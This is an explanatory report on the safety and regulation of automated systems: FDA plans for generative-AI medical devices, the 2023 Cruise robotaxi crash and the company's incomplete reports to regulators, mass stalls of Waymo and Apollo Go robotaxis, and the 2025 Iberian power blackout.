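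The FDA was considering the same question in autumn 2026, having published a discussion paper on 18 August about medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. An FDA (2026) announcement describes a possible system for rating the devices' risk on two scales. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) identifies these as how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Nolla's app would rate high on independence and low on harm. AI Consult would be nearly the reverse, since a clinician makes every decision but a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

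A chatbot that advises patients directly is harder to classify because it only provides information, but no clinician reviews the advice before it reaches the patient. The FDA is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes such advice any less directive. It also suggests assessing devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The agency asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is not policy.

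Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). A developer can compare errors across thousands of patients, while a doctor sees one answer at a time and may be subject to automation bias. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The Chamber, whose members include both developers and hospitals, wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules. This would rely on clinicians to catch errors, though it need not make them liable.

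Responsibility is hard to assign entirely to either developers or hospitals. At Penda, the same model helped much more after managers had fixed delays and coached staff, which a distant developer could not have done. But a clinic can't detect that a supplier has changed the underlying model unless someone tells it or retests the model. A workable division would make developers responsible for the model's accuracy and any changes to it, and hospitals responsible for where and how their staff use it, although patients using a chatbot at home would have no hospital overseeing that use.

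The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, who heads the agency's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance. Such guidance would still not settle who pays when a patient is injured, which is mostly a matter for state law and the courts.

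## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and stopped. A fraction of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The car had no passengers. It belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that had charged for driverless rides since June 2022. Contractors in Arizona could connect to the car when it needed help, but they did not watch it continuously, so nobody checked its decisions before it acted on them.

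Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Stanford CIS (2024), a law school's internet centre, notes that the public version omits much of Exponent's analysis and that the firm has a reputation for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two reports' timelines and drew safety lessons outside their scope. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

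### The first collision

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal and passed in front of the robotaxi. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

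| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
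| 1.83 | It moves off again | Up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with a wheel | |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The car's sensors had tracked the woman correctly for half a minute before she reached its lane. A learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car sped up by 8 mph while she crossed in front of it. The prediction was right, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Accelerating also left less time to react to anything unexpected. If the car had waited for her to clear the road, it would have been slower and farther back when the Nissan hit her.

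About five seconds before the robotaxi reached the woman, its software was predicting paths for her and the Nissan that could meet. The software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they might hit each other. A more cautious design would slow down for a likely collision in the next lane, because nobody can predict where the people and vehicles will end up.

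The Nissan then hit her at about 22 mph without braking, in full view of one of the robotaxi's cameras. She tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof, and within a second the robotaxi's software began to lose track of her. The software did not treat a pedestrian who had just disappeared as still close by, though it could have done so for a few seconds with little downside.

The pedestrian landed 21.5 feet ahead of the robotaxi. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when a command to brake could have prevented contact. The software gave the command about half a second later, when it had detected something in the road but no longer classified it as a person. Braking had slowed the car by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

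A human driver might not have avoided hitting the woman either. Exponent estimates that a driver surprised at night needs 2 to 3 seconds to react and at least 1.1 more to stop, and the Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. A driver who already saw her as a hazard would react in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds and might barely have stopped in time.

It should have been easier for the robotaxi to avoid the pedestrian. Exponent writes that the car may not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping distance, which implies that the car would not have touched her if its software had ordered braking within about 2.1 seconds of that collision.

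### Why the car moved again

When the robotaxi hit something, its software estimated how serious the collision was from the type of object and which side of the car was hit. It treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible person, so its failure to recognise the woman did not affect this estimate, but its error about her position did.

The software calculated the point of impact from the object's last tracked position. The woman was so close to the car that the laser sensors the software relied on detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so it classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a possible person, but it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact like this one.

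The car was already in the outermost lane, so even under this instruction it should have stayed where it was. But its digital map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software still made it pull over. If either the point of impact or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still and not caused the second injury.

Over the next seven seconds, a side camera continuously showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't identify or track them. One wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. Two seconds later, the software detected that a wheel was turning out of step with the others, classified the car as unable to drive properly and stopped it, still without identifying that a person was underneath. Had it not detected the wheel problem, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet while searching for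 a place to stop.

Cruise designed the pullover manoeuvre to bring its cars to a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic. Koopman notes that SAE, the engineering body that defines this term, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Pulling over is sensible after most crashes, because staying in the lane exposes any passengers to a second collision and may block an ambulance. But it is safe only if nobody is underneath or against the car, and the robotaxi had no reliable way to check. The sensor error that hid the woman also led the software to pull over, which was the most dangerous response for her.

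The insulin pump with a false low reading never entered its safe state because it had not detected a fault. The robotaxi detected a collision but chose its safe state based on an incorrect assessment of the scene. Designers can reduce this danger by comparing the harm each mistake could cause. A car that stays put unnecessarily usually holds up traffic, while a car that moves with someone underneath may kill them. When the car may have hit a person and its software can't locate them, the car should stay where it is, even if people rarely end up underneath.

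Koopman recommends that a robotaxi wait briefly for remote staff before moving. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car had been dragging the woman for about three seconds. According to an interviewer's notes, one operator saw her flung onto the hood and heard the bumps. If the car had waited, that operator could have kept it still. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers were anxious to clear the road because the company had faced harsh criticism for stranded cars blocking traffic. Waiting also works badly when many cars need help at once, as later happened to robotaxi fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan.

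He also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A person in the car would probably have noticed that it had run someone over. Exponent agrees that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

Exponent found no faulty hardware and no software malfunction that could have contributed to the incident. Apart from the map, each part worked as designed, but the design was not good enough for this situation. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 for a software update that, according to the company, would have kept the car stationary.

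### What Cruise told the regulators

A Cruise engineer worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees soon knew. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident and didn't mention the Nissan. Well into that afternoon, the press staff were still telling journalists that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

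Cruise also briefed officials that day. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and to answer any questions, but not to bring up the dragging themselves. In the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, a poor connection cut off the end of the video. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the permit for driverless operation, says the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting remembered playing the full video, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched the video without interruptions later that day and immediately asked why the car had moved again.

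Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. Its written report the same day left out the dragging, although the rules require a description of what happened after a crash. Cruise left it out again in a second report a week later and included it only in the third, after General Motors had pressed the company to do so.

Meanwhile the cars were still running the same collision software. On 3 October Cruise's engineering and safety teams had asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly described the crash as an "edge case". The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger from the cars' behaviour around pedestrians and the company's failure to disclose the second movement. Cruise then paused its driverless service nationwide.

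Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that it cooperated and improved its compliance.

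The company had already agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, imposed its maximum fine of $112,500. That was $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) reports that the injured woman received a settlement of $8 million.

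These sums were small compared with the cost of losing the permit. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

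### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Cruise described the crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, but that is too few miles to show how its cars compared with human drivers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has driven much farther. Its record can show whether driverless cars are bound to be more dangerous than people, but it can't show that Cruise's cars were safe, since the two companies' cars run different software.

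The newest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver through January 2025. They compared Waymo's crash rate with an estimated rate for human drivers, regardless of fault. The Waymo crashes come from the reports that NHTSA requires. According to NetChoice, an industry lobby group, the human benchmark comes from police records in the states where Waymo operates, adjusted for vehicle and road type.

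Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo reports 96% fewer crashes with an injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Even at the lower limit of 87%, human drivers would have nearly eight times as many injury crashes of this type. Waymo's cars also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

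One objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi would want the robotaxi compared with a sober driver in a new car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that partly answers this objection. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, many of which have driver-assistance systems. The age of the human drivers' cars therefore explains little of the difference.

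The insurance study did not separate sober or professional drivers from the rest, so the advantage over them may be smaller. But the average driver is a reasonable benchmark for a pedestrian, who can't choose which drivers go past.

Another objection is that people often don't call the police after a minor collision, while Waymo has to report crashes that a human driver might never mention. Researchers therefore have to estimate the missing human crashes, and the result depends partly on that estimate. It also depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that in an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with a reported injury but only 55% lower for crashes reported to the police. People are much less likely to leave airbag deployments and serious injuries unreported, so counting those reduces the problem. Insurance claims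 don't depend on police reports, and Waymo's rate is lower there too.

Deaths are too rare to compare this way. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate of fatal crashes in the United States at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average less than one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles, and an equally dangerous fleet would have no fatal crashes over that distance about half the time.

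Data on serious injuries in a single city have the same difficulty. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where Waymo would expect human drivers to have about 1.2. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, there would still be a 30% chance of seeing no such crashes.

Waymo responds by combining data from its cities and counting serious injuries together with deaths. According to EVwire, it reports 94% fewer such crashes over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026 than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer. That implies about three crashes instead of 48, a difference far too large to be due to chance. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer severe crashes than human drivers on the roads where they operate. It doesn't establish their death rate, because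 fatal crashes may have different causes from crashes that cause serious injuries. Measuring that rate would take much more driving.

A fleet with a low crash rate can still occasionally fail in ways that hardly any human driver would, such as driving off with a person under the car. Crash-rate comparisons would count Cruise's collision as one injury crash whether or not the car had dragged the woman afterwards. Regulators needed a full account of that crash to find the fault in the pull-over manoeuvre.

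## Robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once in San Francisco and Wuhan

Two years after the Cruise robotaxi moved when it should have stayed still, Waymo's cars in San Francisco failed by stopping. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic signals went dark. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions to wait for advice from remote staff, and a few got in the way of an ambulance and fire crews.

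### Why the cars asked for help

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. If the car is unsure, it asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it can cross, and it waits for the answer. These agents advise the car but don't drive it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

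This arrangement worked for the first few hours of the blackout. Some signals were out from noon, but requests for confirmation did not rise far above their usual level until about 5 p.m., according to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so most crossings evidently went well. But all the cars ran the same cautious software and relied on the same agents, which made the blackout a common cause of failure across the fleet.

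### How a support team falls behind

A small team can support a large fleet because cars usually need help at different times. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten agents each take one minute to answer a request, so the team can answer ten a minute. On an ordinary day, six requests arrive each minute and cars hardly wait. In a blackout, 15 arrive each minute for 20 minutes, then six again.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
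|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 50 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 60 | 6 minutes |
| 45 | 0 | None |

During the surge, requests arrive faster than the team can answer them, so the queue grows by five cars a minute. The team answers ten requests a minute, so a new request's wait in minutes is the number of cars in the queue divided by ten. After the surge, the team can spare only four answers a minute for old requests, so clearing the queue takes longer than the surge lasted. Of the 450 requests made in the 45 minutes from the start of the surge until the queue clears, 360 wait more than two minutes.

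Five extra agents would have prevented the queue, but on an ordinary day nine of the 15 would be idle. The queue would also have been prevented, with no extra staff, if the software had sent half as many requests for help.

A real queue can grow faster than this one, because a car waiting in a junction blocks others, which may then need help too. Stanford CIS observed some robotaxis blocking others during the blackout. Clearing such a jam may require freeing one particular car first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats every car separately. An agent could spend a minute advising a car that can't move because the car in front is still waiting for help.

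### What the official records confirm

In late 2026 the magazine Fast Company investigated the blackout using public records. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, about 60 cars that people had to remove, a 40-minute delay to an ambulance, and 31 calls to Waymo totalling almost three hours. Filings by Waymo and the city support these figures, although the calls totalled 2 hours and 36 minutes.

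Waymo reported 1,593 "stoppage events" between noon and 11 p.m. The commission defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), describes them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA reports that someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

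These numbers don't show how badly the cars obstructed traffic. Waymo points out that they include stops caused by ordinary congestion and retrievals of cars that had parked out of the way. But they also count a 40-minute stop the same as a three-minute one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, another Waymo car blocked Grant Avenue, stopping a fire unit on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. At 5:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive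 about the blocked fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

A third case occurred much earlier, at the substation where the blackout began. The first firefighters arrived at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car to make room for more units. Waymo said in its filing that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours. That could still be true if this car had stopped for another reason.

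Waymo told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed answers on its hotline, the intended backup when a car got stuck. One city employee spent 53 minutes on a single call, most of it on hold. Waymo had an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

San Francisco acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout. Its 911 operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the 42 an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. In seven of the incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle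 was 41 minutes late. Neither filing attributes an injury to a stopped car, though they also don't record what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

### The outage in Wuhan

In Wuhan, the fault seems to have been in the robotaxi company's own system. Cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to a police notice reported in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Some stopped in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. Reuters reported that a traffic officer told a Chinese news outlet at least 100 cars were affected, and that police said there were no injuries. The doors could open, but some passengers hesitated to get out.

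Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that other vehicles rear-ended stopped robotaxis, and that passengers couldn't reach customer service for long periods while the app still showed their trips as running normally. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the news site 凤凰网, describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours on an elevated road because neither the SOS button nor the phone in the back seat brought effective help. Luck therefore seems to be part of the reason no injuries were reported.

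Police blamed a "system failure" without explaining it. The Chinese commentary states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a programmed stop on the spot. Experts cited by Internet Info Agency also suspected a communication failure. But neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

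*When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive* describes earlier failures of this kind, in which Cruise's cars lost contact with the company's servers at least four times in 2022. Nearly 60 cars were cut off on 28 June. If the same thing happened in Wuhan, extra agents would not have helped, because the cars would have had no way to ask them for advice. The cars in San Francisco could ask but had to wait for a response.

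In response, China suspended new permits for driverless cars. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to new cities. Baidu also had to stop operating in Wuhan, while its rivals continued their existing services elsewhere. Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. Residents filmed Baidu's cars back on Wuhan's streets in July, some with safety drivers.

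### When stopping is not safe

On an expressway, the traffic behind may run into a stopped car, and in a junction the car can block every direction at once.

The risk also depends on how many other cars have stopped. An ambulance can usually find a way around one stalled car, but dozens may block every route. A car's own sensors can't show how many others have stopped across the city, so the company has to monitor the whole fleet and decide when to take cars off the road.

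The Cruise car should have stayed put because a person might have been underneath. A car that has stopped only because a traffic signal is dark can often cross slowly or pull over without that danger. Moving carries some risk because another driver may fail to take turns, which is why Waymo had its cars request confirmation.

### July and November 2026

Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people had gathered on the waterfront. Some cars stalled in traffic lanes and ran out of battery power. Tow trucks got caught in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number of affected cars at about a dozen, while The Machine Record's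 *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026) puts it in the dozens. Neither article reports any injuries.

As in December, one condition disabled many cars and also delayed the trucks sent to remove them. But according to these accounts, the cause was crowds, road closures and traffic rather than a shortage of remote staff. Human drivers were stuck in the same jam.

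The storm of 18 November was more like the blackout. Cars stopped at flooded junctions, and Lurie counted at least five stranded on flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour before remote staff got her car into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). This time Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm, and it suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. Those steps may have limited the number of stranded cars, but the mayor's count of five can't be compared directly with the 1,593 stops in December, because most of those ended without anyone retrieving the car.

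Stopping at a flood can be the right decision for an individual car, though it may block the road. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 cars after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026). Waymo can avoid both driving into floods and blocking roads by pausing service, as it did at 4 a.m. on 23 November ahead of further storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

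### Fewer questions and faster answers

Waymo can now mark a region as without power, so that cars there request confirmation less often. It has also added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. In December, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. In the queue example, a 55-minute surge would leave 275 cars waiting.

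Fewer requests would reduce the agents' workload, but humans would also check fewer of the cars' decisions. To judge whether the change is safe, regulators would need to know how often agents told cars not to cross before the change, and how often cars that cross without confirmation have a collision or a near miss.

Waymo has been less specific about reserve staff. It told the March hearing that it had increased training for its hotline dispatchers and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but it would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Koopman called the blackout response an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. This seems fair, because a company can predict that a citywide blackout will affect many of its cars at once. Senator Ed Markey,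 who questioned seven companies about their remote staff, has called for federal oversight. Axios reports that network delays varied between the companies, which suggests that each decided for itself how much delay was safe.

California adopted stricter rules in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Emergency officials can also send an electronic geofencing message that declares an area off limits. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Since 1 July, police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance. The rules also set standards for remote staff, require companies to report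 immobilised cars and let the state limit the size of a fleet, according to Automotive Fleet.

The 30-second rule addresses the long waits on the hotline. Geofencing is less certain to work, because a car that is already stuck can't leave the area. The city had sent messages to avoid the area around the Grant Avenue fire at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but a Waymo car was still blocking the street when a dispatcher called at 5:43. A geofence was also in place on 4 July.

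San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them in exercises with the city. It also wants access to data on where cars stop and for how long. Lurie has asked the state to require companies to prove through testing that their cars can handle large public events. Waymo argued in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking, because it had already identified improvements. The later stoppages weaken that argument, since crowds and floods exposed problems that a fix for dark signals would not solve. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reports a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

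China's proposals require more of the car itself. A mandatory national standard, drafted by June 2026, would require a driverless car's onboard system to control the car sensibly when communication is unstable or remote help fails. In August the authorities also proposed a road safety law with specific duties for makers of driverless cars, according to OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026).

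The Chinese standard would matter most in a disaster such as the major earthquake San Francisco is planning for. An earthquake could cut off both electricity and mobile networks, leaving cars at dark traffic signals with no connection to a remote agent. They would then have to get out of the way of emergency vehicles without help.

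## Automatic disconnections, failed alarms and AI in power grids

Robotaxis stop when their software is uncertain, and generators disconnect from the grid when they detect a dangerous voltage. Both responses protect the individual machine, but on 28 April 2025 so many generators in Spain disconnected within half a minute that mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. In the North American blackout of August 2003, a utility's alarm software stopped working, and its operators did not realise this for more than an hour. Each blackout affected about 50 million people. Neither involved machine learning, but investigators documented both in detail, and a machine-learning system in a control room would operate under the same conditions.

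### How a grid controls its voltage

Voltage is roughly the electrical equivalent of water pressure. Spain's main transmission network runs at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Higher voltages can damage equipment, and lower ones can stop it working properly. Operators control the voltage through reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment can raise the voltage by producing reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power.

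Power lines both produce and absorb reactive power, as Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout* (2026). A line produces it at a nearly constant rate, but the amount it absorbs depends on the square of the current. If the current halves, absorption falls to a quarter and the voltage rises. Lightly loaded grids are therefore prone to high voltage. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), this often happens on sunny days because solar panels near homes and businesses meet much of the demand locally.

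Conventional power stations can regulate voltage by continuously adjusting their reactive power. Operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but in Spain they had to switch the reactors by hand. Wind and solar plants can also regulate voltage through their electronic inverters, and Portugal requires them to do so. Spanish rules instead had them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a Spanish solar plant produced less electricity, it therefore absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose.

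### The half hour before the blackout

At 12:03 on 28 April 2025, power on the Iberian grid began to swing about 0.6 times a second. In *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica linked the swings to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz and said they were probably caused by a fault in the plant's controls. A slower oscillation, of a kind already familiar across Europe, followed at 12:19.

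Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol, reconnecting power lines and reducing exports to France, and the oscillations died down. Because the oscillations had lowered the voltage, Spanish operators also disconnected some shunt reactors. All three measures raise the voltage. With more lines sharing the current, each carries less, and lower exports reduce the load further. Most of the export cut came from solar plants in the south, which then also absorbed less reactive power.

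Only ten conventional power stations were controlling voltage that day, few of them in the south. Red Eléctrica asked for another gas plant in Andalusia, but it could not be ready until 14:00.

### How protecting each plant brought down the grid

The voltage began to rise quickly at 12:32. The table follows the sequence of events in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, and in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

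| Time | Event | Estimated loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units cut output or disconnect, and demand on the grid rises | 525 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
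| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power (a megavar is the reactive counterpart of a megawatt). When they disconnected, that absorption stopped, and the voltage at the nearby grid substation rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV. The lines leading north also carried less current, which raised the voltage over a wider area. Each later disconnection had the same two effects.

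A simplified example with invented figures shows how a few bad settings can start such a cascade. Five solar plants share a stretch of grid, and the voltage rises by 5 kV whenever one disconnects. The rules require every plant to stay connected up to 440 kV. Plants C, D and E comply, disconnecting at 441, 445 and 450 kV, but A disconnects at 432 kV and B at 435 kV.

If the voltage drifts up to 432 kV, A disconnects and the voltage rises to 437 kV. B then disconnects, which raises it to 442 kV, so C disconnects. D follows at 447 kV and E at 452 kV. If B's threshold had been 441 kV, the cascade would have ended at 437 kV with only one plant lost. The grid lost C, D and E even though their protection worked properly.

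In Spain, the loss of generation also left the grid short of power, so its frequency fell. Automatic systems cut off customers to reduce demand to match supply. This is the standard defence against a shortage, and it worked as designed, but lines that serve fewer customers carry less current, so the voltage rose further. Meanwhile, a direct-current link kept sending 1,000 MW to France almost until the end, because operators had set it to constant power during the oscillations.

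### Which settings were wrong

ENTSO-E's expert panel of grid operators and regulators found that many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. Others disconnected instantly, when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. According to Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements, and some units measured the voltage away from their grid connection point.

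The Granada transformer's overvoltage protection acted when the transmission grid was at only 417.9 kV, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's adjustable ratio was still set for the earlier low voltage. When the grid voltage recovered, the voltage on the plants' side would have become too high even though the grid was within limits. The protection may therefore have detected a real local overvoltage that a faster ratio adjustment would have prevented.

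Even correct settings left little room for error. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while most of Europe sets the limit at 420 kV. Some older Spanish generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, so they could legally disconnect as soon as the grid exceeded its limit. Newer ones had to withstand 440 kV for an hour. Red Eléctrica points out that these figures are minimum requirements and that plants do not have to disconnect at higher voltages.

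Conventional power stations were also at fault. Several met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time, and Spanish rules imposed no financial penalty for missing them. Red Eléctrica (2026) cites simulations by panel members from outside the company. In these simulations, the blackout would not have happened if those stations had absorbed more reactive power. The company concludes that the operator did not fail.

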